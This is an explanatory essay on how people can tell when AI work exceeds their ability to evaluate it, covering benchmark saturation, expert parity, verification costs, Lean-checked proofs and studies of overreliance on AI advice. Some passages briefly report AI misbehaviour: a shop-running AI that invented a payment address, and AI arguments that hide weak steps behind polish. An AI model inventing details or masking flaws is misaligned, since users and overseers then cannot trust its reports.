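# How practitioners can judge when AI capabilities exceed their own ability to assess them

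## What judging an AI system involves

Judging an AI system means deciding how good its work is. For most of the history of machine learning, the people judging knew the right answers or could ask someone who did. Today, many users ask an AI system to explain a contract they cannot follow or write code in a language they never learned, and then have to decide whether to rely on the result. Chip Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025), compared this to a student marking the teacher's solution.

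A student in that position can check a fair amount by redoing the arithmetic, trying the formula on an easy case, and looking up the theorem that the teacher cites. But if her own answer differs from the teacher's, she has most likely made the mistake herself, so the mismatch is much weaker evidence of a bad solution than it would be if the teacher were marking her work.

More people are in the student's position in late 2026 than even a year ago. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest AI systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts how these systems settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis between May and November. In *Math 2.0*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) observes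 that the person typing the prompt increasingly needs no special expertise to obtain solutions to open problems in mathematics, so the people who obtain these results often can't judge them.

### Scoring against experts' answers

Fraud detection at a bank illustrates the older way of judging an AI system. The bank's analysts first label a set of past transactions as fraudulent or honest. The software then classifies the same transactions without access to the labels, and a short program counts how often the two agree. Because nearly all transactions are honest, a careful bank counts missed frauds and false alarms separately. The analysts label the transactions only once, because the bank can reuse their labels to test every later version of the software.

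*Ground truth* means the answers that a scorer treats as correct, which here are the analysts' labels. The term overstates their certainty, because the labels are opinions, though usually good ones. If the software catches a fraud that an analyst missed, it loses a point. A perfect score requires complete agreement with the analysts, so software that had become better than them would score slightly below perfect.

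Huyen points to two weaknesses in this method. Experts are often too slow, too expensive or unavailable, which is why many people turned to AI. AI systems also now surpass experts on some tasks. To address these weaknesses, Huyen suggests testing whether the output does its job, having another AI system judge it, or comparing systems with each other.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for measuring and comparing AI systems. MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers a wide range of subjects, was the usual benchmark for years. People without specialist training score about 35 percent on it, and experts score about 90 percent in their own fields, according to *Superhuman?*, a One Useful Thing essay from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model.

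A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high on it that their scores no longer separate them. GLUE, a test of language understanding, came out in 2018 and lasted about a year before its makers needed a harder one. MMLU lasted longer, until MMLU-Pro largely replaced it in 2024. The practical ceiling can be below 100 percent because some benchmark questions contain errors, as some of MMLU's do. Newer benchmarks also saturate. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, the gaps between their headline scores were tiny and, according to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, "settled nothing about which model to use". People found the differences by working with the two systems. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*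 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Older kinds of benchmark suit tasks with one right answer. An *open-ended task* has many acceptable answers and no agreed mechanical test of success. For example, nobody could list every good summary of a novel in advance and check a system's attempt against the list. Gibberish is easy to reject, but assessing a fluent summary is much harder and may require reading the novel.

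An *evaluator* is whoever or whatever does the judging. The bank's analysts are evaluators, as is the program that counts matches. A team can also be an evaluator, as can a second AI system that scores the first. The word has recently become a job title. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a new class of professionals who audit AI systems for the companies that make them.

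### Doing, checking, comparing and explaining

An evaluator may be able to do a task, check whether a finished answer is right, judge which of two answers is better, or explain why an answer is right. People treat these four abilities as one because schooling tends to teach them together. Someone who has learned to solve quadratic equations can usually also spot a wrong root, pick the better of two attempts, and explain why the method works, so an exam that tests only solving is a good enough test of the other three.

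Outside the classroom, people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Most people can tell a good song from a bad one, for example, but can't write a song. Some researchers argue from cases like this that judging is generally easier than doing. Huyen treats the question as open, and the answer clearly depends on the task. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game, but rating a single move in the middle of it takes a strong player. Someone who has just finished a long report may need less time to write a summary than to check another person's summary line by line.

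Comparing has its own limits. A listener who can't rate a song out of ten may still know which of two songs she prefers. But if she asks a maths question and gets two different answers, she can't choose between them, since, as Huyen remarks, she asked because she did not know the answer.

The ability to explain a result is the one people most readily assume they can do without. A program can confirm that a proof is valid without helping mathematicians understand why the theorem holds. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) makes this point about the best-known recent case. Whether the missing explanation matters depends on how the result will be used. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) reports a thought experiment of Tao's about a cancer treatment produced by an AI system. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has succeeded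 in a phase 3 trial, but no human understands how the system found it. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course take it. They are probably right about the patient, who needs to know only that the drug works, but a researcher who wants to adapt it to another cancer needs to know more. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest essay on Tao's blog, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that people who lack the crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they end up asking for the wrong answers. The essay is about mathematics, but it describes this pattern as universal.

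An invented example from data analysis shows all four. An analyst at a supermarket chain is good with databases and spreadsheets but has never studied advanced statistics. She asks an AI system to forecast weekly ice-cream sales for each store, and it returns a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each store's sales pattern partly from those of the other stores. She could not have built the model, but she can check its forecasts against the last eight weeks of sales, which she kept out of the data she supplied. If a second system offers another model, she can compare the two by the size of their errors, at least when the gap is large. She cannot explain to a store manager why the model predicts poor sales in July, and she doesn't know whether it would stay accurate in a heatwave unlike any in her records.

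She then asks the same system whether last summer's discount raised sales, and it answers that the discount raised them by 6 percent. She has no withheld weeks to check that number against, because nobody observed the same stores in the same summer without the discount. If another system estimates the effect at 1 percent, she cannot tell which estimate is better. To judge them, she would need to know whether the stores without a discount make a fair comparison, which is most of what she would need to know to do the analysis herself. She can still fluently repeat the system's account of its method to her manager, and neither may notice that she is only repeating it. She has the same skills and data as before, but she cannot check or compare answers to this question.

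*Supervising AI* (Neely, 2026) describes a consultant who spent five hours with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turning a method for mapping workflows into software. The result included code that she could not have written and cannot fully understand. When Claude reported an error that both of them had missed, she was pleased at first, but an hour later she began to wonder how many more errors there were. She could ask why one workflow ranked above another, and such questions revealed decisions that Claude had made on her behalf, but they gave her no certainty about the rest. Her client would also want to know why one workflow had scored higher than another, and she conceded that "Claude told me" is not an answer.

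### Three claims that sound alike

A person who feels out of her depth with an AI system may have any of these in mind:

- The system is better at this task than I am.
- Its work is beyond what I can check.
- Its work is beyond what anyone can check.

People slide down this list easily, and each step needs an argument of its own.

Someone who loses to a chess program every time can still confirm that each move was legal and that her king is in checkmate. Whether a system is "better" than people also depends on the task and the comparison group. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. A later analysis, which One Useful Thing describes, put it at about the 69th percentile of all test-takers and the 48th of those who passed. The same essay notes that GPT-4 could give good medical diagnoses and then get simple arithmetic wrong in a prescription. A junior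 doctor who was worse at diagnosis could have caught the wrong dose. Systems have improved enormously since GPT-4, but their abilities are still uneven. In October 2026 Tao called AI performance "extremely jagged", astounding in some directions and inadequate in others.

An AI system can also be more capable than the people judging it and still be unreliable. METR's best-known measure of progress is the 50 percent time horizon, which Fithian (2026) describes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI system solves with 50 percent probability. A system with a one-week horizon therefore fails at about half the tasks that take humans a week. Someone has to identify those failures, and ordinary checks, such as running the software, can reveal many of them.

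When a practitioner cannot check an AI system's work, someone with different knowledge may still be able to. METR recently had AI systems design new tests of AI for its researchers to score. Most outsiders would have had no basis for assessing the designs, but METR's staff could assess them and judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More time or money can also make checking possible. A manager who cannot verify a book summary in ten minutes could do so in a week, or pay someone who has read the book.

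The last claim, that nobody can check the work, is by far the hardest to establish because it covers every expert and every tool. For example, nobody can yet check a forecast of ice-cream sales in 2040. That would be equally true if the forecast came from rolling dice, so the lack of a check is not evidence that work is either brilliant or worthless.

Because of this confusion, users who assume they can't check a system that is better than they are skip tests that would have taken five minutes, and those who assume nobody else can check it either don't consult a specialist.

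### The joke about Terence Tao

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, tried it on difficult mathematics. He wrote that it could reach a correct and well-written solution with a lot of hints and prodding, but that it did not produce the key ideas and made some non-trivial mistakes. He compared working with it to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He considered earlier models closer to an incompetent student and guessed that one or two more rounds of improvement might produce a competent one.

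According to Huyen, many people joked in response that if it already takes one of the brightest human minds to evaluate this model, nobody will be qualified to evaluate later ones.

Tao's own account of the test shows where the joke makes the slide from the list above. In an interview with Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, reproduced in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), he said he had given o1 a problem he already knew how to solve. He could therefore see it ignore a hint, try an approach that did not work, and get stuck again after he corrected it. Any mathematician who knew the solution could have run much the same test. Tao also said that people had misread his remark. He had been rating o1 as a research assistant for tedious steps, and had not meant that it matched a graduate student in every respect.

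In 2025 a group of leading mathematicians met to devise questions that an AI model could not answer. They found ten, Scientific American reported, but the model's progress in a single year astonished them. One of them, Yang Hui He, compared its work to that of "a very, very good graduate student", then added that it was doing more. By March 2026 Terence Tao was calling current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because they now save more time than they waste. A person can judge a model useful in this way without being able to vouch for every answer. Tao was more wary about correctness. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) reports his warning that AI can produce polished arguments that hide the weak step. His remedy was Lean, a program that verifies a proof line by line.

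In mathematics, Lean took over much of the checking, although it is a program that generates no ideas and is no smarter than Tao or anyone else. The joke had assumed that the next evaluator would have to be a smarter person. Lean can do this checking because mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, which Tao says is unusual in most other disciplines. The supermarket analyst has no such program to check her discount estimate, and METR still needed its own researchers to find that the AI-designed tests were useless.

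## What counts as being past the limit

People can sometimes judge an AI system's work even when the system outperforms them. For example, the proof checker Lean can check proofs by AI systems that outperform mathematicians. Proposed definitions of the limit differ mainly in whether they place it where a system outperforms people or where people can no longer judge its work.

### Expert parity

Huyen observes that AI systems surpass human experts on some tasks, and that experts can no longer serve as the standard for scoring the systems on those tasks. The simplest definition of the limit, implicit in this observation, is *expert parity*, the point at which experts stop being a usable standard.

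Suppose a bank's analysts have mislabelled 20 of 1,000 transactions. Software that classifies all 1,000 correctly agrees with the analysts on 980 and scores 98 percent. A rival that makes ten mistakes, all of which the analysts also made, agrees with them on 990 and scores 99 percent, so the bank would buy the rival. When both systems were still making hundreds of mistakes of their own, the analysts' 20 hardly affected which one scored higher.

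Anyone who uses this definition has to say which experts they mean. A panel of ten cardiologists with a week to confer will usually beat one tired cardiologist at the end of a shift, so a system could surpass the single cardiologist but not the panel. More seriously, expert parity compares how well the system and the experts do the work, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can check the result.

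### The post-comprehension regime

Wrong labels are only one way for a benchmark to fail. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use the name *post-comprehension regime* for the situation in which existing kinds of benchmark no longer measure significant improvement in the strongest language models. They list four conditions, and one of them is enough:

- **A1:** People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier of what the models can do.
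- **A2:** Ground truths are unavailable. Even if a model proposes a reference answer, people cannot practically verify it.
- **A3:** People cannot feasibly evaluate an answer as a whole.
- **A4:** Difficulty labels stop meaning anything, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

Mathematics tests show how A1 comes about. A useful question must be too hard for current models, have a definite answer, and take a reasonable effort to write. Grade-school arithmetic met all three requirements in 2021. A few years later, research mathematicians needed months to produce the few hundred questions in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and by December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro was solving 31.3 percent of the hardest tier. Making a problem longer doesn't help much, since the extra length often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty. That leads to A4. A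 question that every model fails may be deep, may be missing an assumption, or may have no answer, and a person has to nearly solve it to find out which.

People can still do some judging when A2 and A3 hold. A reader who could never certify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that the step on page 31 does not follow from the one before it. That faulty step is a *witness of error*, a short piece of evidence that proves an answer wrong and that someone can check without following the whole answer. Counterexamples, failing test cases and internal contradictions are also witnesses. Marro and colleagues call a field "witness-admitting" if its wrong answers generally have witnesses, and they built a testing protocol for such fields. Mathematics and programming mostly qualify, while matters of taste do not. In the post-comprehension regime, therefore, people can no longer supply an answer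 key, but they can still catch mistakes.

### When a check costs more than the budget

Three economists, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, dismiss the exact threshold of human parity as "economically and philosophically moot", on the grounds that human and machine abilities have different specialisms. They compare prices instead. Their model arranges all tasks along a line from 0 to 1 and gives each task $i$ two costs: $c_A(i)$, the cost of having an AI system do it, and $c_H(i)$, the cost of having a person verify the result. A firm automates a task when $c_A(i)$ is below the wage $w$. It can afford to check the result when $c_H(i)$ is below the verification budget $B$, the most it would pay for that assurance. Two integrals then give the share of tasks that meet each condition:

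$$m_A = \int_0^1 \mathbb{1}[c_A(i) < w]\,di \qquad\qquad m_H = \int_0^1 \mathbb{1}[c_H(i) < B]\,di$$

The bracketed term equals 1 where the inequality holds and 0 where it doesn't, so each integral is the fraction of the line where its inequality holds. With ten tasks of equal weight, a reader can count the tasks where it holds instead of integrating.

Suppose the supermarket chain would pay a person $1,000 to do each of the ten jobs below, and would spend up to $200 checking each one. The costs are invented. The last column uses the model's names for the four possible combinations.

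| Task | Cost to automate (dollars) | Cost to check (dollars) | Zone |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Write database queries | 5 | 20 | Safe industrial |
| Draw sales charts | 5 | 10 | Safe industrial |
| Forecast next week's sales | 10 | 50 | Safe industrial |
| Estimate a discount's effect | 20 | 3,000 | Runaway risk |
| Review a supplier contract | 20 | 900 | Runaway risk |
| Write a strategy memo | 40 | 50,000 | Runaway risk |
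| Stack shelves | 4,000 | 20 | Human artisan |
| Repair a freezer | 6,000 | 50 | Human artisan |
| Decorate cakes | 3,000 | 10 | Human artisan |
| Settle a quarrel between managers | 5,000 | 1,500 | Pure tacit |

Six tasks cost less than 1,000 dollars to automate, so $m_A = 0.6$. Six cost less than 200 dollars to check, so $m_H = 0.6$ as well. Catalini and colleagues call the difference $m_A - m_H$ the Measurability Gap. Here it is zero, even though the chain would be automating three tasks whose results it can't afford to check. The shelves, the freezer and the cakes offset those three in the calculation because they are easy to check but still need people.

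The share that matters is the tasks the chain automates without an affordable check. Calculating it requires a third quantity, $s_v$, the share of tasks that are both worth automating and affordable to check. Here $s_v$ is 0.3, so the unchecked share is $m_A - s_v = 0.3$. If someone found an affordable way to check whether the managers had really made up, the gap would fall to −0.1, but the same three tasks would still lack an affordable check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is a net figure and that $m_A - s_v$ drives the risk, though they still use the gap as their general gauge.

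The model also has a formula for the cost of checking:

$$c_H(i) = \frac{w \cdot t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

Here $t_{fb}$ is the delay before the truth about the result is known, and $S_{nm}$ is the checker's experience. The delay ranges from milliseconds for an error that a compiler reports to years for a venture capital investment. A longer delay raises the cost even if the checker does little in the meantime, because she remains responsible for the result. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can often foresee how something will turn out, but experts also charge more. If a senior checker has three times the experience of a junior one and charges four times as much, her check costs a third more.

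This formula assumes that the truth will eventually emerge. That is mostly true of a contract, where a lawyer can find the bad clause now or a dispute will expose it later. It isn't true of the discount estimate, because waiting won't supply the missing comparison. Catalini and colleagues do allow for a tail of tasks that no budget could make checkable. But the comparison with $B$ doesn't distinguish a check that needs a lawyer's afternoon from one that needs data nobody collected, since both come out as too expensive.

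### Four cases

The definitions disagree about quite ordinary examples.

| Case | Expert parity | Post-comprehension regime | Check costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine's move | Past | Past (A1) | Not past |
| A proof of millions of lines | Past | Past (A3) | Not past, for correctness |
| A statistical report in an unfamiliar field | Not past | Not past | Depends on a specialist's fee |
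| A business strategy memo | Not shown | Past (A2, A3, A4) | Past |

People can assess some AI work even when the AI outperforms all of them. The best chess engines beat every human player, so no grandmaster can reliably grade their moves, and few people could compose a position that the engines misjudge. Yet anyone can count an engine's wins, and even a single baffling move can be tested. Someone can have the engine play several hundred games against itself from the position after its own move, and several hundred more from the position after the move that a grandmaster prefers, and then compare the results. Anyone who distrusts the engine's play in those games can use another engine. These tests use little electricity.

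On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. At a hundred pages a day, a mathematician would need almost seven years to read one. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. People still had to check that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short and experts had vetted it.

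This case counts against part of the argument by Marro and colleagues that tools only postpone the post-comprehension regime. They reasoned that if a formal proof is too long for people to read, people have to trust the AI system that wrote it. Here people had to trust the proof checkers instead of Claude, the system that Alpöge used, and two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Their other reservations about formal proof still apply, namely that somebody may formalise the wrong statement and that many important tasks resist formalisation altogether.

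The same proof is still past the limit for anyone who wants to know why the theorem is true. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own machine checks and found no error, and he is also writing a guide for human readers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that the 265-page draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others and proves none of them outright.

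An AI system might give the statistical report to a data scientist who has always worked in retail. The report concludes that a new alert reduced the death rate among sepsis patients in a group of hospitals. She can rerun every regression, but she doesn't know that an alert may lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients without saving anybody. A clinical epidemiologist would ask about that early on. Because such people exist, the report is not past expert parity, and none of A1 to A4 holds, since those conditions concern what people in general can do. Only the economic definition can account for her difficulty, by comparing the epidemiologist's fee with her employer's budget, and even then she has to realise that she needs one.

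An expert can find a plan plausible without being able to tell whether it will work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship who judges business plans for a living, describes telling Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The system screened 22 ideas and planned a service that would tell equipment salespeople about public projects before they went out to bid. Mollick found the plan plausible and would have been impressed to get it from a team of MBA students, but he could not say whether it would make money. The system estimated the plan's chance of success at 20 to 40 percent.

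Running the business would have given only weak evidence about whether the plan was good. Suppose that good plans of this kind succeed 40 percent of the time and poor ones 20 percent, and that the reader starts out undecided. A success raises the probability that the plan was good from 50 to 67 percent, and a failure lowers it only to 43 percent. To tell good plans from poor ones reliably, one would need to run the same strategy in many similar businesses, which nobody does.

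A memo from an average human consultant would be just as hard to judge, so none of this depends on the AI system being better than people. A reviewer can prove some errors in a memo, such as a market size that someone added up wrongly, but a memo can pass every check of that kind and still recommend the wrong business.

The memo also shows that the economic definition is ambiguous. Catalini and colleagues give business strategy as an example of a task that is costly to automate, because success depends on many subtle factors that are expensive to measure. Yet Mollick got his plan from one prompt. If "automating" strategy means producing a memo that a manager will accept, it is already cheap, and the memo belongs in the runaway risk zone, where the table of ten tasks puts it. If it means producing a good strategy, the cost is unknown, because nobody can cheaply tell when a system has done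 it.

### The jagged frontier

Some would object to looking for a threshold, because AI ability is too uneven to cross one. Mollick and his co-authors coined the phrase *jagged frontier* in 2023 for this unevenness. AI systems do some tasks extremely well and others badly, and how difficult a task seems to people is a poor guide to how well an AI system will do it. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives the example of a shop that Anthropic let an AI system run. The system invented a payment address and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

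*The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) describes the writer Tomas Pueyo's view that the unevenness will not matter for long. He argues that human ability is mostly fixed while AI ability grows quickly, so in time AI will surpass every human even at the things it is relatively bad at. Mollick replied that some weaknesses might persist, especially the inability of language models to learn permanently from new tasks, and that a system is only as good as its worst component. In one of his examples, an AI system reproduced twelve large medical reviews in two days, work that would have taken people about twelve years, but it could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person had to handle those cases.

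By November 2026 Mollick considered Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but he found its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors. When he asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, he found no major factual mistakes. But the first version was joyless, and it confidently interpreted some poems without regard to what Auden had said about them. The system fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but caught none of them on its own. He could not always tell whether he was seeing a weakness, a difference in taste, or his own failure to explain what he wanted. A dull reading of a poem is harder to catch than an invented payment address, because the reviewer has to know the poem. Mollick had already written in April 2025 that working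 out where AI is reliable often takes human expertise (quoted in Willison, 2025).

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI systems perform on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment reported in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). AI agents received the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about how fast AI will progress.

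The experiment also suggests that open-ended work is not always past the limit. Research is among the most open-ended kinds of work, yet these reviewers could judge it because they had spent months on the same questions. Assessing such work is expensive, but sometimes the money and people are available.

If AI systems outperform people most on the tasks that are easiest to check, their superiority does the least harm to assessment, and the work that is hard to judge may be only average. It then seems unlikely that there is a single moment at which AI becomes too good to judge.

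The objection therefore rules out any threshold for AI as a whole, but not a threshold for each task. Catalini and colleagues already treat each job as a bundle of tasks, so their boundary divides the tasks within a profession. Even if Pueyo is right about ability, some tasks would still be harder to check than others. A sudoku solution would take a minute to check and a five-year strategy would take five years, however able the system that produced them.

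### The evaluator's limit

In all four cases, whether someone can judge the work depends on the task, the evaluator, the tools available, and the budget of time and money. The *evaluator's limit* is the point beyond which an evaluator, with given tools, time and money, can no longer tell good work from bad on a given task. Changing any one of these can move the limit. The retail data scientist is past her limit on the sepsis report, but the epidemiologist with the same afternoon to review it is not. A mathematician with a pencil was past the limit on Alpöge's proof, but one with Lean and enough computers was within it a day later.

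A small change to the task can matter just as much. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) lists things that are easy to verify and things that are hard to verify, and some similar items fall into different categories. A formalised proof is easy to verify, but a human-written one is hard. It is also easy to find out whether code passes a particular test, but hard to find out whether it does everything its specification requires.

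The AI system's own ability matters too, because it determines what kind of mistakes the evaluator has to find. Huyen points out that most people can spot an error in a first-grader's sums, but few can spot one in a doctoral student's mathematics. An evaluator who assessed last year's system well may miss the subtler errors this year's system makes on what looks like the same task. The idea behind expert parity is sound in this respect.

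Marro and colleagues' notion of correctness is relative in the same way. They count an answer as correct if nobody proves it wrong, but that verdict holds only for a given set of critics, verifier and budget, so stronger critics might later overturn it.

Reporting the limit as a date, for instance by announcing that AI became too advanced for people to evaluate in 2026, leaves out who was evaluating and what they were trying to judge. It also suggests that people cross the limit once, when it can move in either direction. In the economic model, better records and monitoring can shorten the delay before errors show, which makes checking cheaper, although MIT Sloan's press release about the model, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time a person needs to check AI work as fixed by biology. Cunningham likewise expects AI systems to lower the cost of checking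 in many fields. The cost can also rise even if AI doesn't improve. Catalini and colleagues worry that firms that automate junior jobs will train fewer experienced checkers, and in their formula, halving the stock of experience doubles the cost of every check unless wages fall.

A date also gives a practitioner nothing to act on. The supermarket analyst would do better to write down that she cannot tell, with a spreadsheet and last summer's sales, whether the discount raised sales by 6 percent or by 1 percent. That would help her see possible remedies, such as asking an economist or persuading the chain to choose next summer's discount stores at random. Random selection would give her a comparison she could largely check herself.

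## Whether people can notice that they are past their limit

The supermarket analyst knew which comparison was missing, so she could write down that she couldn't judge the discount estimate. The retail data scientist with the sepsis report is worse off, because nothing prompts her to call an epidemiologist. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues mathematically that cases like hers are to be expected.

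### What a verdict can depend on

Suppose the analyst wants to predict which loyalty-card customers will close their accounts. She gives an AI system twelve monthly rows of past data for each of 1,000 customers, and every row records whether that customer later left. The system picks 80 percent of the rows at random, trains a model on them, tests it on the other 20 percent and reports that the model is right 90 percent of the time.

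That figure is too high because of *data leakage*, which means that information from the test has slipped into the training data. A customer in the test rows almost certainly has other rows in the training data, since the chance that all eleven of her other rows also landed in the test is about one in 50 million. The model can therefore match her by postcode and date of birth and repeat the answer from those rows. It can't do that with new customers, and its accuracy on them might be 65 percent. A careful analyst would keep all of a customer's rows on the same side of the split. If accuracy were 90 percent with that split, it should be roughly the same for new customers.

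Both versions could come with the same summary, that the system trained on 80 percent of the data and tested on the rest. An analyst who has never heard of leakage would approve both, while a specialist would ask how the system had divided the rows and then reject one.

Mahran describes an evaluator by the things she can tell apart. Write $P_A(s)$ for what evaluator $A$ perceives in a piece of work $s$. Two pieces of work are equivalent for her when she perceives the same thing in both:

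$$s \equiv_A s' \iff P_A(s) = P_A(s')$$

This relation sorts all possible work into groups whose members look alike to her. Mahran calls the sorting her *partition*. Four reports are enough to show one:

| Report | Leakage | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Right |
| 2 | Yes | Right |
| 3 | No | Wrong |
| 4 | Yes | Wrong |

The analyst checks the arithmetic and doesn't know about leakage, so her partition has two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. A specialist who checks for both flaws has four groups of one report each. The argument that the limit gives no warning then runs as follows:

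1. The analyst's verdict depends on a report only through what she perceives in it.
2. She perceives the same thing in reports 1 and 2.
3. So she gives both the same verdict.
4. Her sense of how well she has checked a report also depends only on what she perceives in it.
5. So she feels equally sure about both.

Step 3 follows if her verdict is some function $g$ of what she perceives, so that $f(s) = g(P_A(s))$, because equal perceptions then give equal verdicts. She must be wrong about one of the two reports, since approving both lets the leak through and rejecting both discards sound work. Steps 4 and 5 apply the same reasoning to her assessment of her own ability. Rereading report 2 and asking whether she has missed anything won't help, because she would answer the same way about report 1.

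Her approval of a leaky report also looks the same as a specialist's approval of a clean one. If a manager receives both reports with only a note saying "checked", the manager cannot tell which check was adequate.

Step 2 needs some care when the evaluator is a person. If the analyst saw the two versions of the code side by side, she would notice that one line differed. By Mahran's strict definition, she can then tell the reports apart, even though she has no idea that the line matters. The theory is deliberately permissive, so even a program that merely copies its input counts as telling every input from every other. Mahran states explicitly that telling things apart is necessary for competence but not sufficient. For people, it makes more sense to group reports that an evaluator has no reason to treat differently, and the argument works just as well with those groups.

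For the same reason, the analyst can learn only so much about an AI system by marking its work. If two systems each produce 50 customer models for her, and one always avoids leakage while the other never does, both receive full marks as long as they get their sums right. Those marks show that each system can do whatever she knows how to check, but not whether either can do more.

Mahran proves a general version with an *echo test*, in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that she can't distinguish from it. If she tries every input, a system that misses one of her distinctions must fail somewhere. A system that draws all of them can pass, whether or not it also draws finer ones. A pass therefore establishes a minimum but no maximum. That minimum is low, because the test only checks distinctions, and even the program that copies its input passes. Harder questions don't raise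 the minimum, because they demand more of the system without helping the analyst tell report 1 from report 2. To learn more, she has to become a better marker or find one. Any better marker will still have blind spots that only someone else could point out.

### Limits that people notice

Step 5 of the argument is that the analyst is equally sure about both reports, but she could instead be equally unsure. Someone who receives two proofs in a language she cannot read can't tell them apart either, and she knows it. Under the theory, the analyst can't sense that report 2 in particular is the bad one, but she could still sense that reports of this kind are beyond her.

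People do get general warnings that they are past their limit. A reader who gets lost on the second page knows that she needs help. Mathematicians could see that a 250,000-page proof was too long to read, and Ethan Mollick realised that he could not say whether his AI-written business plan would make money.

A fluent answer is dangerous when the reader wrongly believes she has followed it. Grawitch (2026), in *AI Performs Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right*, points out that people who lack the knowledge to judge an answer rely on other cues, such as whether it is well organised and sounds like an expert. Those cues were never foolproof, and AI systems can now produce them whether or not the answer is right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes how users also lose a way to judge their own ability. A novice could once learn something about her ability from her essay, because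 it read like a novice's work. With an AI system's help, she can hand in work that looks like an expert's and learn nothing about her ability from it.

In practice, people will therefore notice their limit only if they still feel unsure when they read a fluent answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the AI model the researchers chose got them wrong almost every time. In most experiments, participants in the AI groups decided for each question whether to ask for advice, but in experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically. In some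 groups, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining cost nothing.

The table gives the percentage of questions that participants declined.

| Experiment | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1a | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| 4 | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |

Only experiment 2 measured confidence. When no money was at stake, participants without AI were right 28 percent of the time and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI, they were right 10 percent of the time and rated it at 76. Having money at stake made people ask for advice less often and answer somewhat more accurately, but those with AI available still declined to answer far less often than those without it.

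These experiments show how easily people can lose the feeling of not knowing. People without AI declined to answer between a sixth and nearly half of the questions, while people who saw an AI's answer rarely declined, though they presumably remembered the films no better. The results don't show that AI leaves people worse informed in general, because the researchers picked questions the AI would get wrong. The participants couldn't have known this, and deferring to a system that is usually right is sensible. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models often answered all but the hardest of the questions correctly.

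### How well people judge their own scores

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, looked for the same problem in a task where AI mostly helps. They gave people 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, then asked them how many they had got right. In the first experiment, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on every question. On average, they scored 13.0 and guessed 16.5, which was higher than anyone's actual score. Many had just pasted in the question and accepted the answer.

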